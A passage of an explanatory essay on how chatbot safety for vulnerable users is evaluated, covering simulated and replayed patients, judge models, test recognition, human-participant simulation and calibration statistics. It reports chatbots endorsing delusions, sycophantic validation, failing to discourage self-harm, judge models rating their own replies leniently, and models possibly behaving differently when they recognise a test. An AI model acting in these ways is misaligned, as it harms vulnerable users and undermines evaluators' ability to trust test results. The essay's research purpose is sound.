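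The user's messages are therefore authentic, but they don't change with the replies of the model under test. If the new model tells a man that he has probably not discovered a new law of physics, he still thanks the chatbot for believing in him in the next message, because he wrote that message to the original chatbot.

| Test | Source of the user's messages | Does the user react to the target? | Length |
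|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 profiles | Yes | Up to 10 turns |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B with 30 personas | Yes, but distress follows a schedule | 16 turns |
| Moore and colleagues | 18 real people | No | Up to 20 messages, with more history in some tests |

In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, and GPT-4o in 50.3 per cent. The figure for the original replies was 86.2 per cent, although GPT-4o had written most of those too. One explanation is that the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in a random half of its replies, and researchers kept only those replies, the originals would score 100 per cent and a rerun of the same chatbot would score about 50. The original conversations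 may also have included instructions from OpenAI or memories of earlier chats that the rerun lacked. Comparing the two reruns therefore gives much better evidence that OpenAI's models have improved than comparing either with the original logs.

Another way to give every model the same messages is to write a script. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. A script makes models easy to compare, but, like a replay, it can't show how a person would respond to a good answer.

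### Whether longer conversations are riskier

In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users with mania or psychosis. But the simulated user is trying to make the chatbot fail, so its eighth message is usually a harder test than its first. The increase could therefore come from the harder messages rather than the length of the conversation.

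Aquilina and colleagues found that how quickly distress developed made no detectable difference to the average results. In conversations involving a delusion, the longer a model had gone along with the user's premises without a break, the less likely it was to direct the user to help (r = −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was mildly positive (r = 0.26). The researchers suggest that each premise the chatbot accepts makes it harder for the chatbot to object later. This is plausible, but some models may also be more agreeable than others, and so both accept more premises and suggest help less often.

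An experiment within SIM-VAIL is better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. The team took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more on a scale from 1 to 10, replaced it with a safer one, and let both versions of the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, replies in the corrected version scored 0.41 points lower on average, with no clear sign that the difference was fading. The effect is small, but it came from changing a single reply.

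DelusionEval comes closest to isolating the effect of conversation length, because the researchers could add earlier parts of the real conversation while leaving the tested stretch unchanged. With 350 more messages of history, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 per cent. In another analysis, the researchers estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Some other behaviours, including sycophancy, showed no clear change.

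So a long history probably makes some failures more likely, and tests of 10 or 16 turns could understate the risk to people who have talked to a chatbot for months. But the added history is mostly bad replies from an older chatbot. A safer model might never have let the conversation get to that point, and its own long conversations might go better. In Lost in Delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 started suggesting help early in conversations that involved a delusion, and by the eighth turn it was doing so almost every time it replied.

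### A rating of a reply is not a patient's outcome

All these scores describe what the chatbot wrote. A doctor who calls a reply harmful is predicting its effect on a patient, and nobody has checked these predictions. In Steinhardt's scheme, the tests answer question B, and the doctors' opinions substitute for an answer to question A. The correlation of 0.41 between doctors suggests that one doctor's opinion is a weak substitute, at least for single exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues write that only prospective research with clinical oversight could show whether such replies would worsen psychosis.

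The lack of data on outcomes matters most when two good qualities, such as warmth and firmness, conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally unlikely to confirm a delusion, but Claude dismissed the user's feelings more (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). A user who feels dismissed might leave the conversation and call a relative, or might switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. The scores don't show which is more likely, so we can't use them to decide how much warmth to give up for a firmer reply.

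A trial could partly answer whether scores from simulated users predict effects on real people, without exposing anyone to extra risk. Researchers could recruit people with a history of psychosis who already use a chatbot, and randomly give half of them a version with the guidance on delusions that worked in Lost in Delusion. The others would keep using their usual chatbot, and clinicians would follow both groups for several months. If the group with the guidance had fewer relapses, the scores would have predicted a real benefit to patients.

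### Simulated users who look for a weakness

A simulated user told to make the chatbot fail may be much more persistent than most patients. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. One of its 50 virtual patients is a 29-year-old father in a rural area who has recently stopped drinking and doesn't trust doctors. He presses the chatbot to act as his private therapist and keep it secret. In one mode, the patients increase the pressure according to a plan, while in the other they look for weak points in each reply and press on those.

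Both modes led to similar numbers of failures within 20 turns, but the first failure came, on average, at turn 4.64 with the adaptive patients and at turn 9.21 with the others. A test that stopped after five turns would therefore find many more failures with adaptive patients, even with the same chatbots.

Tests with persistent simulated users can also rank chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 5 per cent of vulnerable users press a chatbot as hard as these simulated patients do.

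| | Fails with persistent users | Fails with other users | Fails overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Chatbot B | 30% | 6% | 7.2% |

An evaluator who simulated only persistent users would choose chatbot B, which fails more people.

OpenAI has found some evidence of this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested ways to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. In cases where the rate changed by at least half, prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had failed on them predicted the right direction 7 times out of 13, about as often as chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it 12 times out of 13. These cases concerned disallowed content, such as sexual material, so the result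 may not carry over to mental health.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every way a conversation might go wrong. That makes sense for the variety of failures, but the results don't set a minimum for how often chatbots fail real patients, since the simulated users were trying to make them fail. Searching for failures is still worthwhile because it helps companies find problems they can fix.

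### Models that judge themselves

A judge model may overlook faults that it shares with the target. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for this by having four of the target models act as judges. On average, a model rated its own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The team found no general tendency for judges to favour other models from the same company.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns, including its own, and the count of two bad conversations in 90 comes from those scores. It also played the simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not a target, scored the whole conversations. The researchers write that no model judged itself in any of their analyses, which is true of the whole-conversation scores but not of the turn scores.

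As a check, the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and Claude's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90. The researchers note that this is still better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score comes from the original test, which used Claude models as user and judge. A fair comparison would require GPT-5 to test the other chatbots too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did behave best, though the size of its lead is uncertain. When GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5.

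Agreement between two judge models does less to rule out faults that most language models share. If training has biased both judges toward warm and validating replies, they may both overlook the same harmful one. Only people can provide an independent check. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. Each assistant agreed with the judge model more than with the other assistants, and the main results were the same whether the human or the model grades were used.

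### Target models that recognise a test

A chatbot that recognises that a patient is simulated might behave more carefully than it would with a real one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot said it was being tested, and the doctors rated 80 per cent of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated the simulated user's realism without knowing which model had written the messages, and the researchers edited the messages to make the typing more varied. But human raters may miss cues that a language model picks up.

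If a target model does not mention something about a user, that is also weak evidence that it failed to detect it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, including Steinhardt, gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 users, some of them well-known AI researchers. The models behaved slightly differently with the researchers; for example, they were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said. Yet they mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. The team warns that tests with made-up names may not predict how models treat real people, but it did not test whether models can detect a simulated patient.

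Williams and colleagues measured recognition more directly by showing GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asking whether each was a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations. This supports using replays, as DelusionEval does. But the conventional tests included exam questions and coding tasks, which were recognisable by their format, and a simulated patient may be much harder to identify. Replays can also contain clues. In DelusionEval, the software that replaced people's names sometimes added professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

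A chatbot could also behave worse if it recognizes that a user is simulated. Moore and colleagues found that one Qwen model's reasoning often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, although the messages came from real people. A simulated patient who sounds a little too dramatic might lead a chatbot to do the same, and the test would then overstate the danger.

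To find out how much this matters, evaluators could mix simulated conversations with donated real ones on similar subjects and ask the target model, in a separate session, which ones are tests. If it can tell them apart, they could rewrite the simulated messages until it can't, then rerun the test and see whether the scores change.

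## Whether simulated people respond as real people do

The simulated patients in these tests only had to draw out a chatbot's usual behaviour. Some researchers also want to use simulation to predict how people would respond. They describe an experiment to a language model, have it answer as a participant would, and treat the difference in its answers between conditions as the effect on people. If this worked for experiments on chatbots, evaluators could answer Steinhardt's question A as easily as question B. So far, researchers have mostly tested this method on people's answers and choices within a single session, which should be easier to predict than changes over months.

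### Deciding whether to rely on an unfinished answer

Rel-A.I., a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, measures how readily people rely on an AI. Participants see a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, then decide whether to use that answer or look one up themselves. In one experiment, 50 people made this choice for 90 questions from five subjects, including mathematics, philosophy and law. Some openings were confident ("I'm certain it's"), some moderate and some doubtful ("I'm not sure it's"). Across the subjects, people relied on an average of 87 per cent of the confident answers and 9 per cent of the doubtful ones. The subject mattered much less; for example, people relied on 90 per cent of confident answers about college mathematics and 83 per cent of those about law.

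Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same questions to language models instead of people. The table shows the results for four models, based on the probability each assigned to relying on the answer. The first error column covers the 15 reliance rates (five subjects with three kinds of opening), and the second covers the 30 differences between pairs of subjects with the same kind of opening. All errors are in percentage points.

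| | Error in reliance rates | Error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 43.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 35.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Repeat of the human study (calculated) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Human average for each kind of opening, with no effect of subject | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Mistral Small did best, but it relied on only 43 per cent of confident answers, about half the human rate. It relied on 11 per cent of doubtful answers, close to the human rate of 9 per cent. It therefore got the direction of the largest effect right, but its gap between confident and doubtful answers was 32 points, compared with 77 for people. On the differences between subjects, it did worse than a rule that assumes no difference.

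These differences are hard to match because they are so small. Even a simulation that used the exact true rates would miss the published differences by about 2.5 points, because of chance in a sample of 50 people. Only eight of the 30 differences are clearly distinguishable from zero. The human data are therefore too noisy to confirm that a simulation is good, though they can show that one is poor.

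The figure of 3.5 points for a repeat study is also a calculation, since nobody has repeated the experiment. Wang and Hu generated artificial samples from the published rates, treating every decision as independent even though each person made 90 of them. They couldn't account for which decisions came from the same person because Zhou and colleagues had not released individual participants' choices. They also had to guess which questions had come with which openings.

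Finally, they tested only models from 2024 that anyone can download, with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The leading commercial models of 2026 might do considerably better.

### Larger comparisons with surveys and experiments

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation that gets 68 per cent right would score 85 per cent (0.68 / 0.80).

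In April 2026, the team revised the paper under the title *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In the new abstract, simulations based on the interviews score 83 per cent, and those that also used the person's answers to other survey questions score 86 per cent. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 74 per cent, so a two-hour interview added just 9 points. The scores also describe opinions that people already hold, so a model could predict a woman's views on taxes very well and still be wrong about whether a conversation with a chatbot would change them.

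Two large projects have compared simulated effects with real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated effects correlated with human ones at about 0.85 in 70 American survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues studied in 2024. The correlation was about 0.5 in 156 psychology and management experiments that Cui and colleagues studied in 2025. Part of the gap may come from differences in how noisy the original human studies were.

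Hewitt's team used GPT-4. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation rose to 0.91 after the team corrected for noise in the human results, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. GPT-3.5 scored 0.82, while two versions of the older GPT-3 scored only −0.09 and 0.25. Newer models can be much better at this, but GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of people with no special training.

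A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated effects are the right size. If three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is three times too large. In both projects, the models overestimated the human effects on average. Such overestimates would inflate the harm estimated with Steinhardt's two-question scheme.

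Cui and colleagues also found that simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the original studies' main effects, depending on the model. But the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where the human study had found none. At these two rates, if researchers tested 100 ideas of which 20 had a real effect, simulations would show significant effects for about 16 of those 20 and about 66 of the other 80.

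| | Ideas | Significant in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 20 | 16 |
| No effect | 80 | 66 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

Of the 82 significant results, 16 (20 per cent) are real, the same share as picking ideas at random would give. The true share may be higher, because both rates are the highest any model produced and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Significance is also a poor test for simulations, since researchers can generate so many answers that even a trivial difference becomes significant.

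Other comparisons also gave mixed results. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a project in which Claude 3.5 simulated more than 19,000 participants from 45 studies of media and communication. It reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects and 68 per cent of all 133 effects. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a test on nine laboratory experiments about business operations, Qwen-72B reproduced seven of the results and the much smaller Qwen-7B only three. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent when a study dealt with sensitive topics such as race or gender.

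### Real and simulated customers

A simulated user has to keep up a conversation, whereas a survey requires only one answer at a time. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both groups had to get the same GPT-4o customer-service agent to help them with tasks such as returning an order. These tasks have a correct outcome that software can check, unlike a conversation about somebody's distress.

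The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user to tasks on which it had always succeeded. Its average success rate with simulated users was 50 per cent by design. With American participants it was 45 per cent, but the two averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At each level of difficulty, the real and simulated rates differed by about 15 points on average. With the participants, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and 39 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent.

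Selection probably explains some of this gap. All five simulated attempts at a task may have failed by chance, and a simulated success rate of zero can only be wrong by being too low. Five more simulated attempts at each task would have shown how much of the gap was real.

Selection is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups did tasks from the same set. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also lower for the second group, at 39 per cent compared with 51 per cent for the first, and an evaluator who used only simulated customers would have missed this difference.

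The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that switched to a newer simulated user between two tests could mistake the resulting rise in success rate for an improvement in its chatbot.

The real and simulated conversations were similar in length, but simulated users were polite in 39 per cent of their messages and real people in 20 per cent. Simulated users also asked questions roughly twice as often. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the user for 62 per cent of the failures with real people and 40 per cent of those with simulated users. Real people misunderstand instructions or follow only some of them, so simulations of emotional conversations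 may miss harms that begin when a person misreads a chatbot's reply.

### Why accurate answers can give the wrong effect

A simulation can predict people's answers accurately but still be wrong about what changes those answers. In the following invented example, researchers simulate a trial of a companion chatbot and measure loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No chatbot | Companion chatbot | Effect |
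|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 44 | 47 | +3 |
| Simulation A | 54 | 57 | +3 |
| Simulation B | 46 | 45 | −1 |

Simulation A is 10 points too high in both groups, so its errors cancel and it gets the effect exactly right. Simulation B is never more than 2 points out, yet it suggests that the companion makes people less lonely. In general,

simulated effect = real effect + (average error with the chatbot − average error without it)

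so what matters is whether the error is the same in both conditions. Hullman and colleagues credit this condition to Perkowski, who worked it out for simulations of particular individuals.

In Wang and Hu's results, one of the two kinds of accuracy improved while the other worsened. As the Qwen models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, their error in reliance rates fell from 43.5 to 30.9 points, but their error in the differences between subjects more than doubled. In another test, Wang and Hu gave a smaller model, Phi 3.5, various personas, such as someone who habitually checks answers. This cut its error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in the differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

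Errors in simulated responses are likely to depend on the condition. Language models have learned from many articles about lonely people and their chatbots, so a model that reads about a companion app may give answers that fit those articles. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a model may steer its answers towards what the researchers seem to want. This demand effect would be stronger in whichever condition made the hypothesis more obvious.

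Too little variation among simulated people can also make an effect look larger than it is. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the language models in one study nearly always chose 19 or 20. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to make studies comparable. If a chatbot raises loneliness by 3 points and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.15 standard deviations. A simulation with the same 3-point effect but a standard deviation of 10 would give 0.30.

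Estimates can be badly biased even when most of a model's answers are correct. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate. Using those labels in place of human ones biased an estimate by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

### Correcting the simulation with a human sample

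Researchers can estimate a simulation's error from real people and then remove it, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. They measure *n* people and have the model predict each person's answer. The model also answers for *N* other simulated people from the same population, where *N* can be very large because simulated answers cost little. The plain version of the estimate is

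mean of the *N* simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) among the *n* people

Suppose a model predicts an average loneliness score of 40 for 100,000 simulated people. For 500 real people, it predicts an average of 42, but their measured average is 50. The model's predictions are 8 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the population is 40 + 8 = 48. This is lower than the 50 measured in the human sample because the model's predictions suggest that these 500 people are 2 points lonelier than the population. To estimate an effect, researchers would do this calculation for each condition and subtract one result from the other.

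The method removes the simulation's bias on average, however large it is, provided that the real and simulated people come from the same population and the model has not trained on the participants' answers. Any one estimate can still miss by chance. If *Y* is a human answer and *f* the simulated answer for the same person, the variance of the plain estimate is

Var(*f*) / *N* + Var(*Y* − *f*) / *n*

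The first term almost disappears when *N* is very large. The second depends on how well the model predicts individuals:

Var(*Y* − *f*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2ρ √(Var(*Y*) × Var(*f*))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. Now take 500 people, a correlation of 0.5, and the same variance σ² for real and simulated answers. The second formula gives σ² + σ² − σ² = σ², so the variance of the estimate is σ²/500. Researchers would get exactly the same precision by ignoring the simulation and averaging the 500 human answers. The model's predictions explain some of the variation between people, but subtracting them adds just as much noise.

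A better version gives the simulation less weight. Prediction-powered inference, as statisticians call it, starts from the human average and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the two simulated averages:

mean human answer − λ × (mean simulated answer for the *n* people − mean of the *N* simulated answers)

With λ = 1 this is the plain estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. When *N* is very large and the variances are equal, the best value of λ is simply the correlation, 0.5. In the loneliness example, the estimate becomes 50 − 0.5 × (42 − 40) = 49. Its variance is

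(1 − ρ²) σ² / *n* = 0.75 σ² / 500 = σ² / 667

so the 500 people and the simulation together are as informative as about 667 people. The next table applies the same formulas to other correlations.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Plain estimate is worth | Best-weighted estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 313 people | 521 people |
| 0.35 | 385 people | 570 people |
| 0.50 | 500 people | 667 people |
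| 0.70 | 833 people | 980 people |
| 0.90 | 2,500 people | 2,632 people |

The plain estimate can be less precise than one based on the human answers alone. At a correlation of 0.2, adding an unlimited number of simulated answers loses as much precision as discarding 187 of the 500 people. The weighted version avoids this loss as long as the human sample is large enough to estimate the weight well.

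In practice, the gains have been small. In an experiment on moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. In two social surveys, the largest gain was 14 per cent. The formula gives gains of this size when the correlation is about 0.35. Better models should increase the gains, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days and no model can predict that.

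Trials often already have a predictor that is easier to obtain than a simulation. Researchers who study loneliness usually ask about it at the start, and a person's starting score may well correlate at more than 0.5 with their score a month later. Adjusting for starting scores makes the estimate more precise, much as adjusting for a simulation's predictions does. A simulation is therefore useful only if it predicts something about later loneliness that starting scores do not.

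### The human sample has to wait as long as the effect

Calibration removes only errors that appear in the human sample, so researchers need human outcomes from the same point in time as the effect they want to estimate. For example, to estimate a chatbot's effect on people after a year, they have to measure some people after a year.

Correcting a simulation with only immediate human answers can leave large errors in its long-term predictions. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months. Suppose a simulation had predicted 15 points at first and 12 points after ten months. Researchers with only the immediate human answers would find the first prediction 2.1 points too high, subtract 2.1 from both, and expect an effect of 9.9 points after ten months, more than five times the real one. The simulation's main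 error was in how quickly persuasion fades, which answers collected on the first day don't measure. Models that try to represent a person's changing state also need to be checked against later human answers.

Calibration can therefore make a long trial somewhat smaller but not shorter. With a gain of 13 per cent, a trial that needed 1,000 people at its last survey would need about 890. The saving might be worthwhile when participants are expensive to recruit and follow.

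Attrition can bias a calibrated estimate too. Guerdan and colleagues combine calibration with reweighting. Their estimate remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct.

### Choosing what to test on people

Simulations can help researchers decide what to test even if they aren't accurate enough to replace people. Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false alarms. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary human study, which would reveal the mistake.

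The correlations between simulated and human effects support using simulations to choose what to test on people more than they support replacing people. Suppose a company has 200 ways of wording a chatbot's advice to see friends more often, and can afford to test ten of them on people. On average, the wordings would lead to 2 extra meetings a month, with a standard deviation of 1 across wordings. Ten chosen at random would therefore average 2. If the effects follow a bell curve and the simulated effects correlate with the real ones at 0.5, the ten that do best in the simulation would average about 3. With a correlation of 0.85, they would average about 3.7. Even the weaker correlation would make the human trial a much better use of money, and it wouldn't matter if the simulation had exaggerated every effect.

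However, both correlations come from comparing different experiments, whose effects can vary widely. Two hundred wordings of the same advice are much more alike, so they may be harder for a model to rank. The Rel-A.I. replication gives some reason for concern. Mistral Small predicted the right direction for four of the eight differences between subject areas that were clear in the human data. A rule that people rely on AI slightly more in mathematics and algebra predicted all eight correctly, although Wang and Hu devised it after seeing the results.

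Small effects are also the hardest to predict. In simulated social situations that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were smaller ones. Many of the effects in long trials, such as the effect of sycophantic advice on social satisfaction, are small too.

Anthis and colleagues suggest making simulations more accurate by giving the model long interviews or people's own messages instead of a few demographic facts. They also suggest asking it to forecast results as an expert would, since a model that plays a participant may give overly agreeable answers. They want researchers to publish simulated predictions before collecting human data, which would prevent them from reporting only the successes. A year-long trial is well suited to this because recording a prediction on the first day takes almost no effort.

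When researchers use a simulation to screen for harm, the larger danger is that it will miss a harm. If a company runs human tests only on the chatbot features that looked harmful in simulation, those tests won't reveal harm from features that looked safe. The company could also test a few features chosen at random from those that looked safe. If these harm people about as often as the flagged features do, the screening isn't working.

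## Simulating how a person changes over time

Most of the simulated people discussed so far had a fixed description. For example, an evaluator might tell a language model to play a lonely 34-year-old who has just moved to a new city, and have her talk to a chatbot. Repeating this on thirty simulated days would not show whether the chatbot makes her lonelier, because she would start every session from the same description and be about as lonely on day thirty as on day one.

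To show a lasting effect, a simulation needs a state, meaning a record of the things about a person that can change, such as her mood and beliefs. It also needs a rule for how each conversation alters the state:

next state = *f*(current state, conversation, other events)

The program has to save the simulated user's new state for the next session and use it when writing her next message, so the chatbot replies to a slightly different person each time.

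In 2026, several teams built simulators in which a person's state changes over time. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) carries the user's state over from one message to the next, because a reply can change what the user believes or needs. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared environment where actions have delayed outcomes. For example, cancelling dinner with a friend could mean fewer invitations a month later. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulates students whose stress, happiness, self-reliance and dependence on AI change as they talk to each other and sometimes consult a chatbot. It compared six chatbot styles with no chatbot, over 15 days and in a longer run of 50 days, and the outcomes differed between styles.

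A simulation can easily include a group without AI, which most of the human trials lacked. But whoever writes the rule *f* largely decides what the comparison will show. *Mind2Dialogue* states that its state variables control the simulator and do not measure anybody's real mental state.

### An invented example with three variables

Clinical researchers sometimes model a mental disorder as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, an approach that Mitchell and colleagues suggest applying to conversations with chatbots. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a simulator could do this. A woman has scores from 0 to 100 for anxiety, avoidance of other people, and isolation. Anxiety makes her avoid people, avoidance isolates her, and isolation makes her more anxious. Each week she also talks to a chatbot that tells her not to worry and that she can skip any event she is dreading.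 A judge model reads the conversation and decides that it lowers her anxiety by 4 points and raises her avoidance by 10:

anxiety next week = ½ × anxiety + ½ × isolation − 4

avoidance next week = ½ × avoidance + ½ × anxiety + 10

isolation next week = ½ × isolation + ½ × avoidance

All three scores start at 50 and would stay there without the chatbot.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
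|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 50 | 46 | 44 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| Avoidance | 50 | 60 | 63 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| Isolation | 50 | 50 | 55 | 59 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

The scores go into the instructions for the language model that writes her messages. At the start she might ask whether to join her colleagues for a drink on Friday. By week 4 she might write that she told them she was ill again, which gives the chatbot something new to reassure her about.

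In a four-week study that measured only anxiety, this chatbot would appear to help. Her anxiety rises above its starting level in week 5, as the effect of isolation catches up with that of reassurance. The timing depends on the strength of each link. If isolation contributed a quarter of next week's anxiety instead of half (and her current anxiety the other three-quarters), her anxiety would not exceed its starting level until week 19. To choose between these two versions, researchers would have to measure anxiety, avoidance and isolation repeatedly in real people, because the realism of her messages doesn't show which version is correct.

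Small errors in the rule also build up. Suppose the judge model overestimates the effect of every conversation on some score by half a point, and each gain is permanent. After 60 conversations the score is 30 points too high, far more than most of the effects in the human trials. Comparing two simulated groups removes the error only if it is the same in both.

A simulated person can also change because the language model drifts from the persona. Mitchell and colleagues note that most simulators cover only a few sessions, and that it remains difficult to keep a persona recognisable while letting the person's life and goals change. If a simulated man becomes cheerful in session 40, the chatbot may have helped him, or the language model may have failed to keep his character consistent.

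### A patient with a network of symptoms

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated patient a network of linked psychological factors, though without numbers like those in the example. They started from 516 psychotherapy cases from the journal *Clinical Case Reports*. Each network contains a patient's thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, along with outside events. An arrow joins two of these if one causes, triggers or reinforces the other. The network for a 23-year-old woman with post-traumatic stress disorder after a car accident, for example, includes the accident, the thought that she was in danger, fear, poor concentration and missing work. GPT-5 wrote much of the material linking the case reports to the networks and turned each case into six patient profiles, 3,096 in total.

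The team used this material to train two small language models, the Observer and the Actor. The Observer reads a short profile and generates a network for it. The Actor then plays the patient, with the network in its instructions. If the chatbot or therapist asks about driving, the question may activate the patient's fear, and then whatever the arrows from fear lead to. The Actor writes down the newly activated state before it writes the patient's words, and its instructions forbid it to reverse an arrow or skip a step. Between 1 and 16 per cent of the arrows start hidden, to represent connections that patients have not recognised, and the conversation can reveal them.

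A reply therefore changes which part of the network is active, but not the network itself. The method has no score for how strong the fear is and no rule for carrying a change into a session a month later. If a chatbot spent weeks convincing the woman that driving is safe, the arrow from driving to fear would be as strong as before. SimAI simulates how someone with a given problem reacts during a conversation, which is useful for testing chatbots, but it doesn't simulate the problem getting better or worse over months.

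To train the Actor, the researchers had it produce five conversations from each version of a network. The Observer reconstructed a network from each conversation, and training favoured the conversation whose reconstruction was closest to the original. This teaches the Actor to express the network it has been given, whether or not that network is correct. If a case report reversed cause and effect, training would reward the Actor for playing a patient with the same mistake.

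Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then interviewed SimAI and three older patient simulators for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. It scored 3.87 for staying consistently in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others. The team suggests that more varied behaviour may look less consistent. Inconsistency may be harmless in a short interview, but in a simulation of several months it could make a patient appear to recover or relapse for no reason.

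The team also had 42 simulated users hold long conversations with three chatbots, starting from text written in advance. GPT-4o had the worst average risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best.

None of these evaluations compared a predicted change with a change in real people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not show that the networks match what drives real patients, and call for validation against longitudinal human data. The UK trials of warm and cold chatbots could provide a first check for simulators with a lasting state. A good simulator should reproduce how the warm chatbots' appeal faded over twenty sessions, though a match would be weak evidence if the results were in its language model's training data.

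### How a rational user can become certain of something false

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a far simpler simulated user, which is a mathematical model rather than a language model. The user's state is a single number representing its confidence in one of two answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, the true answer is that they are safe, and the user starts out undecided.

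Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random according to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70 per cent of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two new facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the false one, as a report of a bad reaction to a flu shot might.
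3. The chatbot replies with one claim. An impartial reply passes on one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is untrue. The share of sycophantic replies is π.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She assumes that every reply is impartial.

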